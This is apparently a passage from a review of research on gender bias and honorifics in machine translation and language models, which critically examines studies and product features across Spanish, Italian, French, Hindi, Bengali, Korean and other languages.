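The correlation doesn't measure a system's overall skew toward one gender, so the researchers also used GRAPE, the score that compares a gender's share of the translations with its share of the workforce. All the systems overused masculine forms. The next table lists the five highest masculine scores for Spanish among jobs done mostly by women. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

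| Occupation | Women in the job | Masculine score | Highest possible score | Implied masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 12.7 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 6.6 | 104% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 95% |

The cashier score is impossible because it would mean that 104% of cashiers were translated as masculine. Rounding is too small to explain this, so either the score or the employment figure must be wrong. The French score of 6.6 is possible, but only if nearly every cashier was translated as masculine.

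Because GRAPE's ceiling is uneven, the order of the five jobs follows women's share of the workforce and provides very little evidence about the systems. The tailors' 98% may partly reflect Spanish vocabulary, since Stanovsky and colleagues list *sastre* as having no feminine form.

The Basque study describes overuse of the feminine as rare and very weak. It mentions only ten cases with a feminine score above 1, mostly caused by translation errors or ambiguous words. The highest score, 3.09, arose when one system translated *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, as *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force. But a feminine score can exceed 1 only if women hold less than half of the jobs in an occupation, so a system could translate every nurse, receptionist and cashier as a woman without scoring above 1 for any of them.

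Nursing was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as feminine, with scores of 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French. The Spanish score would be the maximum possible if women held about 85% of nursing jobs, but the study doesn't give their share. Even if the share were 80%, a score of 0.18 would mean that 94% of the translations were feminine. Male nurses may therefore have been almost or entirely missing from the translations, which would be a substantial bias against them.

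The study's conclusion that the masculine excess was larger still holds. A feminine score of 0.18 corresponds to an excess of at most about 15 percentage points, whatever women's share of the job is. For receptionists, the masculine excess was about 82 points.

### From Spanish and English into Basque

Translation into Basque usually requires no choice of gender, so the same researchers tested whether the gender of the people in the source text affected translation quality. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from FLORES+, a collection based on news, travel and children's texts, and wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each. They then used two automatic scores to compare Basque translations from 15 systems with human references.

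Most differences were small, and five of the 60 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. About three would be significant by chance if gender had no effect. Three of the five favoured men and two favoured women. Batua, a Basque translation service, did better with the masculine version of the Spanish sentences on both scores, but the difference on one was only 0.43 points out of 100.

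In 60% of the sentences, the original Spanish used a generic masculine, and a few systems had more trouble with feminine sentences in these cases. Swapping the gender in these sentences also changes the meaning. *Los investigadores* can mean researchers of any gender, while *las investigadoras* means only women. A Basque translation then has to add a word for "women" or lose that information, so a lower score may reflect a harder sentence rather than worse treatment of women.

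### Choosing between two people in English

*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) also tests the choice of English pronouns, but each sentence mentions both a man and a woman. It contains 3,950 items in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. GPT-4 generated most of the English originals, Google Translate produced the first versions in the six languages, and people checked and corrected both. In 1,567 items, the context determines the pronoun. For example, an Indonesian item says that Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music and *dia* ("he/she") wants to be a professional athlete, so the translation should use "she". In the other 2,383, either pronoun could be correct, as in a Turkish item that says Sally and Adam are rivals and *o* ("he/she") runs faster.

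Google Translate answered 55% of the reasoning items correctly. It used "he" in 85% of them, although "he" was correct in only about 52%. Always writing "he" would have scored nearly as well, so Google Translate barely used the context. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 89%, but a stereotype or a nearby word could still mislead it. When an uncle was an astronaut and an aunt was a chef, it wrote that "she" often prepared food in zero gravity.

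In the ambiguous items designed to bring out stereotypes, Google used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%, while GPT-4 used "he" 60% and "she" 22%. The ratio of "he" to "she" was 5.9 for Google and 4.3 for GPT-4 in items about leadership, but 2.8 and 1.5 in items about traits associated with women. Both systems therefore showed a stereotype as well as a masculine default, since they preferred "he" even for feminine traits, but much less strongly than for leadership.

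A wrong guess does more damage when the sentence names both Sally and Adam than in "he/she is an engineer", because "He runs faster" then means that Adam is faster. Either pronoun is wrong for the ambiguous items, since it adds a fact that the Turkish leaves out.

The reference answer is less convincing. Zahraei and Emami accept only "one", as in "One runs faster", and reject "they" because it could refer to both people. GPT-4 used "they" in 13% of the stereotype items and got no credit for it. Its overall score of 36% therefore comes almost entirely from the reasoning items, because it rarely gave the required word on the others. Zahraei and Emami also trained a version of mBART on similar items, which scored 88% on a held-out test. Much of that gain came from learning to write "one", and the model became slightly worse at ordinary translation.

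### What occupation templates leave out

Most of these tests use short invented sentences about jobs. Thousands of translations are then easy to compare, but a system can improve on such sentences without handling gender better elsewhere. Saunders and Byrne retrained translation models on 388 sentences, most of them like "The engineer finished her work", and one of their methods raised WinoMT accuracy by up to 30%. They also made a training set without any WinoMT jobs, to check that the models weren't only learning the names of unfamiliar professions.

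Adjectives and verbs get much less attention, although they caused much of the correction work in the Italian biographies that Savoldi and colleagues studied. Prates and colleagues tested 21 adjectives and found that "guilty" was never translated with "she", while "shy" was translated with "she" more often than "he". Judging by the percentages, however, each adjective had only 11 translations, so "shy" was translated with "she" four times and "he" three times. Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, covers adjectives, agreement, words for prestige and nouns with one form for both genders, but uses only 175 sentences.

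Counting genders also misses differences in word choice. Kappl found that machine translation from German into Spanish used *maestra* for female teachers and *profesor* for male ones. Both words have the right gender, so both count as correct. But *maestra* usually suggests a primary school and *profesor* a secondary school or university, so the translation can give a woman a different job from a man with the same German title.

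## Translations that avoid the choice or show both forms

The translation tests above compare systems by the gender they pick. A human translator who doesn't know a person's gender can instead reword the sentence, use a newly coined form that marks neither gender, or supply two versions. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) gives several Italian versions of a sentence about being surrounded by one's friends. The table adds a feminine version to show the third option.

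| Approach | Italian version |
|---|---|
| Generic masculine | Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici |
| Neutral rewording | Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me |
| New forms with an asterisk | Mi piace essere circondat\* da\* mie\* amic\* |
| New forms with a schwa | Mi piace essere circondatə daɜ mieɜ amicɜ |
| Both forms | Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici / Mi piace essere circondata dalle mie amiche |

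The neutral version means roughly "I like having friends around me". *Persone*, "people", is always feminine, so *amiche* has a feminine ending whatever the friends' gender. This version is only one word longer than the masculine, but another neutral version, which also keeps "my", has 13 words instead of 7.

### Rewording without gender

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, tested whether language models can reword translations in this way, and whether they do so only when it is appropriate. Their test, mGeNTE, has 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament debates for each of four target languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. In 750 of them the gender is open, as in "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". In the other 750 the English shows the gender, for instance by calling a commissioner "he", and the translation should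 keep it. Without these sentences, the test would reward a system that removed gender everywhere.

Professional translators wrote a neutral version of every sentence, including those with a clear gender, and some of these rewordings lost information. German *Menschen in Rente*, "people in retirement", is a close match for "pensioners". One Spanish translator wrote *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour", which avoids the masculine article *los* but turns a claim about pensioners in general into a claim about some of them. Another sentence begins with the claim that "we women" suffer most in war zones. An Italian translator replaced "we women" with *persone come me*, "people like me", and two of the three German translators wrote only *wir*, "we". Both versions lose the speaker's point that women suffer most.

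Savoldi and colleagues tested five open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. Each model received four worked examples, labelled the English sentence as gendered or neutral, and then translated it. The labels were mostly right, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94 across models. The models also translated gendered sentences well. But they often used gendered forms when the English left the gender open, even after labelling the sentence correctly. In many combinations of model and language, more than half of the translations that followed a "neutral" label were gendered. The main exceptions were Qwen in Spanish and German, and Phi in German.

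The accurate labels are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Savoldi and colleagues searched for gendered sentences using words such as "Mrs" and "him", and kept such words out of the ambiguous half, so a program that only looked for those words would also label most sentences correctly. Qwen may work similarly. When the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output, the English sentence had little influence on the label "neutral", while words like "he" and "she" were often among the strongest influences on the label "gendered".

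Qwen's translations depended more on the guidelines and on the neutral translations among the worked examples. The label had about the same influence whether the translation that followed was neutral or gendered, so it seems to have had little effect on which wording Qwen chose. That would explain how a model can give the right label and then the wrong translation.

Larger models generally produced more neutral translations. Qwen did best overall, though Phi, with only 14 billion parameters, came second in German and Greek. The prompt also affected the results. Savoldi and colleagues tested prompts with and without two elements: an opening that described the model as a translator specialising in gender-neutral language, and a list of guidelines, such as using collective nouns. Results were best with both elements and worst with neither, and the larger models gained more from them. Without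 them, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models, while Qwen still did well. Even the simplest prompt included a definition of the task and the four examples, so someone who just asks for a translation would probably get fewer neutral forms.

Neutral translations were rarest in Greek and Italian. The models translated Greek less well in general, but their Italian was otherwise as good as their Spanish, so poor general translation quality can't explain the Italian result.

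### Scoring a task with many right answers

Three professional translators independently neutralised the same 200 sentences in each language. Their versions were identical in 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. They changed only the references to people in an existing translation, so general differences in style can't account for much of the variation. However, half of the sentences stated a gender, and awkward cases such as "we women" probably lowered the agreement.

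The translators may have agreed on what counts as neutral, since *Menschen in Rente* and *Personen im Ruhestand* ("persons in retirement") both do. But a score based on similarity to one human reference would penalise many good neutral translations. For neutral rewording, a rule that no word reveals a person's gender is therefore a better reference standard than a list of correct forms. In a long document, a system that translated each sentence separately might also refer to the same pensioners in three different ways, and readers could take them for three groups.

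Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o as an automated judge. It lists every phrase in the translation that refers to people, marks each as masculine, feminine or neutral, and checks it against the English. A translation counts as neutral only if all of these phrases are neutral. When the researchers compared the judge with native speakers on 1,000 of the models' translations, it was right 92% of the time, with an accuracy of 96% in Spanish, 92% in Italian and 89% in both German and Greek.

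The judge was less reliable on neutral translations than its overall accuracy suggests. Most of the translations were gendered, so a judge could reach a high accuracy while making many mistakes about the neutral ones. The accuracy of 92% and the average F1 of 0.87 for the two categories together imply an F1 of about 0.95 for gendered translations but only 0.79 for neutral ones. In Greek, the implied F1 for neutral translations is about 0.67, so the judge's errors may have distorted the Greek results.

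If the models never gave a neutral translation of a sentence with a stated gender, the same arithmetic suggests that they succeeded in translating roughly a quarter to a half of the ambiguous sentences in the sample neutrally.

### New forms in Italian and French

Piergentili and colleagues point out that rewording suits formal and institutional writing, so parliamentary debates are well suited to it. It is harder with words for relatives, such as "parent" (*genitore* or *genitrice* in Italian). Rewording also conceals gender, while some nonbinary people want a form that openly includes them. Italian writers have tried several such forms, including replacing the gendered ending with an asterisk or with a phonetic letter, *ə* in the singular and *ɜ* in the plural.

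Piergentili and colleagues built Neo-GATE to test whether models can produce these forms. It has 841 English sentences from GATE, a test set in which nothing reveals the gender of the people mentioned. The Italian translations contain 2,479 words that need a new form. Placeholders mark the endings and articles, so researchers can insert the asterisk, the schwa or any form that people invent later.

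The table shows results for the asterisk. The "right" columns give the share of the 2,479 words for which the model produced the correct new form. The "misplaced" columns give the number of other words with an asterisk per 100 words that needed one.

| Model | Right, no examples | Misplaced, no examples | Right, best prompt with examples | Misplaced, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 43% | 46 | 56% | 45 |
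| Mixtral 8x7B | 13% | 52 | 49% | 84 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 0% | 0 | 10% | 13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 17 | 5% | 18 |

With the schwa, GPT-4 got 28% of the words right without examples and 59% with the best prompt, which asked for an ordinary masculine translation before the inclusive one. Mixtral came close to GPT-4 only by putting new forms on many words, including some that don't refer to people. When translating "They asked everyone to remain silent", for example, it put a schwa on *rimanere* ("to remain") and *silenzio* ("silence"). Some of the forms counted as misplaced may be acceptable, though, because the count includes correct new forms on synonyms that aren't in the reference translation.

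*FairTranslate* tests new inclusive forms in French. It contains 2,418 sentence pairs, made from 806 sentences that each have a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. The translation of "An engineer works at an industrial site" begins *Un ingénieur travaille*, *Une ingénieure travaille* or *Un.e ingénieur.e travaille*. The researchers first asked four models simply to translate the English sentences. They then added a moral instruction, which described the model as free of gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly, and a linguistic one, which listed forms such as *iel*, a pronoun that combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"). The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences were translated with at least one inclusive form.

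| Model | Plain request | Moral instruction | Linguistic instruction | Both instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

Even the best result is below 11%, but the test makes success difficult. In the linguistic instruction, the researchers told the models to use new forms "only if explicitly requested" and otherwise to use the ordinary masculine or feminine. They added this because the models had started to make every sentence neutral. The prompt never requested inclusive forms, so a model that followed the instruction strictly would have produced none.

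Of the 806 English sentences, 310 contain no clue to the person's gender, and each of these also appears with a masculine and a feminine answer. A system that always gives the same translation can match only one of the three answers. The count may also be too low, because the instruction suggested forms with a raised dot (*un·e*), while the published list of forms to count uses full stops (*un.e*).

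The 246 sentences in which "they" refers to one person are better evidence of a real weakness. Gemma usually translated the pronoun as a plural, most often *ils*, and still did so in nearly half of the sentences when the prompt encouraged inclusive language. Some of these sentences allow a plural reading, but most don't, so the model misread the English as well as lacking a French form for singular "they".

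French writers haven't settled on one set of inclusive forms. "Teacher" can be written *enseignant.e*, *enseignant/e*, *enseignant-e* or *enseignantE*, and some writers use the pronouns *al* or *ul* instead of *iel*. The researchers supply a dictionary that converts their forms into others, so that a test doesn't have to count a different convention as an error. Developers have a harder problem, because they have to choose one convention for everybody or ask users which they prefer.

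All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do when a user requests a particular form. They are more informative about what models do without such a request. Piergentili and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT, given no special instructions, never used new forms when translating ambiguous English into Italian.

### Double translations in products

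The best-known translation products mostly show both a masculine and a feminine version. Google began doing so in December 2018. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) explained that Google's earlier single translations had reproduced existing biases. The table summarises the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Product | Translations covered | What the user can choose |
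|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Google Translate | Single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish; sentences from Turkish into English | Feminine or masculine version |
| April 2020 | Google Translate | Adds sentences from English into Spanish, and from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English | Feminine or masculine version |
| Early 2023 | Microsoft's Bing | Sentences from English into Spanish, French and Italian | Feminine or masculine version |
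| With iOS 17 (2023) | Apple's Translate app | Sentences from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese | A gender for each person |

Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how Google translated Turkish sentences. A classifier decided whether each sentence left a person's gender open, as Google estimated about 10% of Turkish queries did. For those sentences, the translation model produced a feminine and a masculine version. A final check discarded the pair if anything other than gender differed, even if the only other difference was "really" in one version and "actually" in the other. Because the check was strict, users saw both versions for only about 60% of the sentences that qualified.

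Google changed the order of these steps in 2020. The new system, which Johnson (2020) presents in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, translated the sentence once and checked whether the translation specified a gender that the source didn't. If it did, the system edited the translation to produce the other version, which made it easier to keep the rest of the wording the same. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Google measured bias by how often a translation specified a gender that the source left open. The new method reduced this bias by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. For Turkish, it reduced bias by 95%, compared with 60% for the older method.

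Those four languages were all translated into English, where often only the pronouns have to change. To translate English into Spanish, Google extended the older method, which had missed up to 40% of eligible queries.

Microsoft's *Research Focus* (2023) announced a Bing feature that shows both feminine and masculine translations, and the publication of its test sets, now known as GATE. According to Microsoft's *Bing Search*, a user who translated "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue" into Spanish in March 2023 saw one version with *nuestra abogada* and one with *nuestro abogado*. Each GATE sentence mentions one to three people of unknown gender, and its alternative translations within Spanish, French or Italian differ only in their gendered words. Researchers can therefore use GATE, unlike WinoMT, to check whether a system offers every version it should. *Evaluating Gender Bias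 in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) describes a follow-up for translation into English, which also includes neutral versions with singular "they" where such versions are accurate.

Google still offers double translations, according to a June 2026 copy of its help page, but only for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The versions appear in alphabetical order by the name of the gender, so in English "feminine" comes first. Double translations don't work with every option in Google Translate, and a user who saves one version has to save both.

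In February 2026 Google also added suggestions from its Gemini models and a button for asking questions about a translation. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (2026), Sheets presents these features as help with idioms and tone and doesn't mention gender. A user could presumably ask for a different gender, but only after noticing that the system had chosen one.

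### Sentences with several people

Two versions are often too few. The double translation in the opening table covers a man with male or mixed-gender friends and a woman with only female friends. A woman with mixed-gender friends needs a third version, *circondata dai miei amici*.

The same problem arises with "The secretary was angry with the boss". An all-masculine and an all-feminine version leave out a female secretary with a male boss, and the reverse. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, developed the method that Apple uses to cover all four combinations. Their system writes a single translation with a pair of forms wherever gender matters:

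(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

It also links each pair to an English word. "Secretary" controls the first two pairs and "boss" the third, so a user who chooses a female secretary gets *La secretaria* and *enojada* together. The user makes only one choice per person, however many combinations there are. When the English states a person's gender, the system should offer no choice for that person. In "The lawyer fought to keep his child, who is a gangster, safe from the judge", the lawyer stays masculine while the child and the judge each get two forms.

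Garg and colleagues extended GATE from three target languages to six and added sentences in which the gender is clear. In Spanish, their system offered alternatives for 92% of the sentences that needed them, and 94% of the sentences for which it offered alternatives did need them. In Russian, the weakest language, the figures were 77% and 81%. The individual pairs of alternatives matched the reference much less often, 62% of the time in Spanish and 38% in Russian. Many of the mismatches probably come from different but acceptable wording, since a version of the method that started from the reference translation reached 88% in Spanish and 87% in Russian. General translation quality stayed the same in German and Spanish and fell slightly in the other four languages.

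More alternatives can also mean more errors. An earlier rewriting program that accompanied GATE was right 95% of the time when it changed a masculine Spanish translation into a feminine one, but it made only 40% of the changes it should have. Garg and colleagues raised this share to 69%, but accuracy fell to 90%. In Italian, they raised the share from 32% to 59%, while accuracy fell from 91% to 79%.

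Linking the words that describe the same person can also keep that person's gender consistent. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) cite an Italian translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" that makes "dry" feminine (*asciutta*) and "nice" masculine (*bravo*), although both describe the same person. Their annotation scheme numbers each person in a sentence so that researchers can detect such switches. They applied it to Italian translations by mBART and TowerInstruct and found that both older models still overused the masculine.

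mGeNTE can't show how well models deal with mixed cases. Savoldi and colleagues edited sentences in which one person needed a gendered form and another a neutral one, so that a single treatment would be right for the whole sentence. This makes scoring simpler, but it removes a difficulty that real texts contain.

### Effort and acceptance

A double translation leaves the decision to the user, which works well for a single sentence but less well for a long text. A woman translating her biography could avoid much of the correction work described earlier by choosing the feminine once. But Garg and colleagues' method links words only within a sentence, so unless it were changed, she would have to choose again in the next one. Double translation also doesn't work when nobody is there to choose, such as when a website automatically translates thousands of product reviews.

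Neutral rewording needs no decision from the user, and most official rules allow it. It makes text longer, which matters more in a subtitle or on a button than in a parliamentary report. New forms such as *amicɜ* add almost no length, but some public bodies prohibit them, and readers who don't know the convention may not understand them. A system that used them by default would therefore produce text that some users couldn't publish.

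The double translations in these products cover only masculine and feminine forms. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* lists neutral forms and nonbinary identities as future work, and Google described nonbinary gender as a future goal in 2018. A user who needs a translation about a nonbinary person can ask a language model for neutral wording or new forms, but much of what the models of 2024 produced needed correction.

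## Honorifics and noun classes

Rewording a sentence or showing two versions can leave a person's gender open, but neither works as well for respect. A translation app could show a Hindi sentence about a doctor with both *ve* and *vaha*, but only one version would honour the doctor. Gendered forms such as *el* and *la* don't rank people in this way.

The right form also depends on who is speaking and to whom. Bengali, which its speakers call Bangla, has three words for "you". Sijan, Rifat and colleagues explain in *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) that speakers use *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers and as a polite form for younger people, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. A woman's students might call her *apni*, while her sister might call her *tui*.

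Sometimes two people in a conversation should use different forms. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student speaks to a teacher in the most refined style and the teacher may answer in the most casual one. A system that made both use the same style would treat them equally but give at least one of them the wrong style.

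Equal treatment can therefore mean equal respect, which is using the same form for people who differ only in gender, religion or origin, or equal fidelity to custom, which is following each group's customs equally well. These two standards conflict when the customs themselves are unequal.

### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia

To study how writers customarily use honorifics, Mukherjee and colleagues collected just over 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, nearly all about individual people, with a few about gods, animals and fictional characters. They chose Wikipedia because newspapers used honorifics for almost everyone, while social media users may drop them in anger, as cricket fans do when their team loses. Wikipedia's editing policy doesn't specify which form to use.

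GPT-4o labelled the pronouns and verbs in the opening paragraph of each article as honorific or plain. It also recorded eight features of the article's subject, such as gender, age and fame. To check the labels, two native speakers of each language annotated 100 articles. Its labels matched theirs on 93% of the Hindi articles and 85% of the Bengali ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for Hindi but only 0.47 for Bengali. The native speakers agreed with each other more closely, with kappas of 0.97 for Hindi and 0.89 for Bengali.

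In most of the Bengali errors, GPT-4o labelled an honorific article as plain. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it labelled 22 of the 100 Bengali articles as plain, and that the native speakers considered 13 or 14 of those honorific. One possible reason is that the honorific and plain words for "his" or "her" differ by a single small mark, and Bengali writers use the two spellings interchangeably. In Hindi, only about a fifth of the plain labels were wrong.

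GPT-4o labeled 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi articles as using honorifics. A later passage in the paper swaps these figures, but the first version is correct because it matches the abstract, the data tables and the separate figures for men and women. The true Bengali share is probably higher, since GPT-4o missed many honorifics.

Mukherjee and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the odds of an honorific when the other features stayed the same. A positive coefficient means the feature raised the odds, and a negative one means it lowered them.

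| Subject of the article | Hindi coefficient | Hindi articles | Bengali coefficient | Bengali articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.45 | 7,750 | 0.42 | 7,630 |
| Female | −0.34 | 2,941 | 0.23 | 2,787 |
| Over 60 | 0.30 | 2,936 | 0.92 | 2,796 |
| Under 18 | −0.84 | 66 | −0.61 | 65 |
| From the speakers' own culture | 0.05 | 6,665 | 0.13 | 5,644 |
| From another culture | −0.39 | 4,066 | −0.17 | 4,910 |
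| Famous | 0.79 | 10,408 | 0.90 | 10,119 |
| Infamous | −0.81 | 83 | −0.65 | 130 |

To compare men and women, a reader has to subtract the women's coefficient from the men's and raise *e* to the power of the result. In Hindi, the difference is 0.45 − (−0.34) = 0.79, so the odds of an honorific were about 2.2 times as high for men as for women. In Bengali, the difference is 0.19, so the odds were about 1.2 times as high.

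Most women in the Hindi articles received honorifics, despite the negative coefficient. Without adjustment for other features, Hindi articles used honorifics for about 82% of men and 68% of women. In Bengali, the figures were 88% and 85%. The Bengali gap is small enough that GPT-4o's labelling errors could account for it. The Hindi gap of 14 percentage points is harder to explain that way, unless GPT-4o made many more errors in articles about women.

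Mukherjee and colleagues describe the Hindi result as a gender bias that may reflect one in society. By the standard of equal respect, the result is strong but not conclusive evidence of bias. The regression didn't include profession, so the gap could partly reflect different customs for politicians, actors and athletes. It also put everyone from 18 to 60 in one age group. Malala Yousafzai, one of the paper's examples, gets honorifics in Bengali and plain forms in Hindi. She became famous as a teenager, so Hindi editors may have been responding to her youth as well as her gender.

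Some of the other differences are easier to defend as custom. Few readers would expect honorifics for R. E. Dyer, the officer associated with the Jallianwala Bagh massacre. Foreigners' lower odds of receiving honorifics are more debatable, because they suggest that writers in both languages show more respect to people from their own culture.

### How six models used honorifics

Mukherjee and colleagues next tested GPT-4o and five smaller models, including Krutrim-2, which is designed for Indian languages. They told each model a subject's gender, age, fame and other features and asked for a paragraph in Hindi or Bengali. They also had each model write a paragraph in English and translate it. In some prompts they named a subject from Wikipedia, and in others they asked for an invented character. GPT-4o again labelled the results.

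The table shows what share of paragraphs about named subjects used honorifics. The last column shows whether the model was more likely to use them for male or female subjects when it wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, according to regressions like the one for Wikipedia.

| Model | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated | Honorifics more likely for |
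|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 56% | 85% | 49% | Women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 38% | 100% | 50% | Women |
| Krutrim-2 | 71% | 35% | 97% | 53% | Women |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 64% | 99% | 63% | Men |
| Gemma 7B | 73% | 50% | 27% | 47% | Men |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 29% | 76% | 35% | Men |

Three of the models favoured women in both languages and three favoured men in both, so the models didn't simply copy Wikipedia's preference for men. The Bengali results for Llama and Qwen are weak evidence, though, because these models used so few plain forms that a handful of paragraphs could determine which gender they appeared to favour.

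Translating from English reduced the use of honorifics in 10 of the 12 comparisons in the table. For example, GPT-4o used them in 85% of the paragraphs it wrote directly in Bengali and in 49% of those it translated. This is one of the study's most useful results, because it compares each model with itself and doesn't depend on Wikipedia. English "he" and "she" don't indicate respect, so a model translating them has to infer the right form from the rest of the paragraph. With invented characters, honorific use again fell in both languages for four of the models, but it rose for Gemma and Mistral.

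The comparison between the models and Wikipedia is less reliable because it uses the reversed percentages. Correcting them changes whether a model used honorifics more or less often than Wikipedia in 7 of the 48 comparisons. For example, GPT-4o used honorifics for 80.8% of invented characters in Hindi, which is above the correct Wikipedia figure of 77.9% but below the reversed figure of 86.6%. The paper also describes Qwen as the model closest to Wikipedia, especially in Hindi. With the correct Hindi figure, Qwen's average distance from Wikipedia is 13.3 percentage points, only slightly less than Gemma's 14.0.

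Even with the right figures, Wikipedia is a doubtful baseline. The sample is 1,000 "culturally balanced entities" in the abstract but 10,000 per language in the description of the method. If the researchers balanced the sample to include more foreign or infamous people than Wikipedia has, custom would call for fewer honorifics. Also, a model could match Wikipedia's Hindi figures only by reproducing their gap between women and men, which would satisfy fidelity to custom but violate equal respect.

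The native speakers sometimes disagreed about the right form. When asked which form they would use in an article for a general audience, they chose honorifics for 81% of the Hindi subjects and 91% of the Bengali ones. The kappa between the two speakers was 0.75 in Hindi and 0.60 in Bengali, well below their agreement on which form an article already used. A scoring system that accepts only one answer would therefore penalise a model for some choices that a native speaker would make.

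### Choosing a word for "you" in Bengali

Sijan and colleagues allowed for such disagreement in their test. Native speakers wrote 590 short scenes in which one person addresses another, and the model had to choose *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*. In one scene, a mother angrily asks her teenage son about his studies. In another, a teenage boy asks an elderly cobbler to clean his shoes, so age and social class may call for different pronouns. For 157 scenes, the annotators accepted two pronouns and either counted as correct, so random guessing would be right 42.2% of the time across the whole test.

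The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the questions about forms of address, including titles and family terms, accuracy ranged from 46% for Llama 3 8B to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models were too polite much more often than too familiar. Their errors were most common when an older person addressed a younger one and in informal settings. Sijan and colleagues suggest that Bengali training text is mostly formal.

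The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the mix of scenes. A model can err only by being too familiar when *apni* is the only right answer, and only by being too polite when *tui* is. If more scenes called for *tui* than for *apni*, a model that guessed at random would also look too polite.

When two pronouns were acceptable, five of the six models whose probabilities the researchers could obtain typically gave almost all the probability to one. These models will therefore rarely produce the other pronoun, even though native speakers consider it equally suitable. Sijan and colleagues see this as a failure to reflect how people speak, but it isn't necessarily an error, because the prompt asked for only one answer.

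The same test directly measures how well models follow different groups' customs. Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh use different words for some relatives. A mother's sister, for example, is *khala* to most Muslims and *mashi* to most Hindus. When models used the wrong community's term, they usually gave a Muslim term to a Hindu speaker. The imbalance was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 models, though each made only 24 to 65 errors of this kind. Most people in Bangladesh are Muslim, so the models may be defaulting to the majority's words. Even so, they serve Hindu users less well, although neither set of terms is more respectful than the other.

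### Korean, Japanese and Javanese

Mukherjee and colleagues considered including Japanese and Korean but found mostly neutral pronouns and verbs in the 100 Wikipedia articles they looked at in each language. Whether someone has to mark respect can therefore depend on the kind of text as well as the language. An encyclopedia article can describe a person without ranking them, while someone speaking to that person in Korean has to choose a speech level for the verb.

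Korean grammar has six speech levels, although two are falling out of use. In *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (2022), Yoon, Yoo and colleagues illustrate them with questions for a bank. "Who is responsible?" is *nuga damdanghamnikka* in the formal *hapsyo* style, *nuga damdanghaeyo* in the polite *haeyo* style and *nuga damdanghae* in the casual *hae* style.

In *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) showed that formality can affect how a system translates gender from Korean. They tested two ways to refer to someone without showing gender: the informal *kyay*, for a person of the speaker's age or younger, and the more formal *ku salam*, "that person". The researchers combined each with 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions, and wrote every sentence with and without the polite ending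 *-yo*. They then translated the resulting 4,236 sentences into English with three commercial systems.

| System | "She" or another feminine word after *kyay* | The same after *ku salam* |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| Naver Papago | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Kakao Translator | 3.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the other translations were masculine, so translations of the formal sentences almost never referred to a woman, whatever the job or description. Cho and colleagues suggest that formal texts, such as news articles and technical reports, refer to men more often. The two Korean expressions also imply different ages, so age as well as formality may have affected the translations. In either case, a test that used only one expression would have misrepresented Google Translate.

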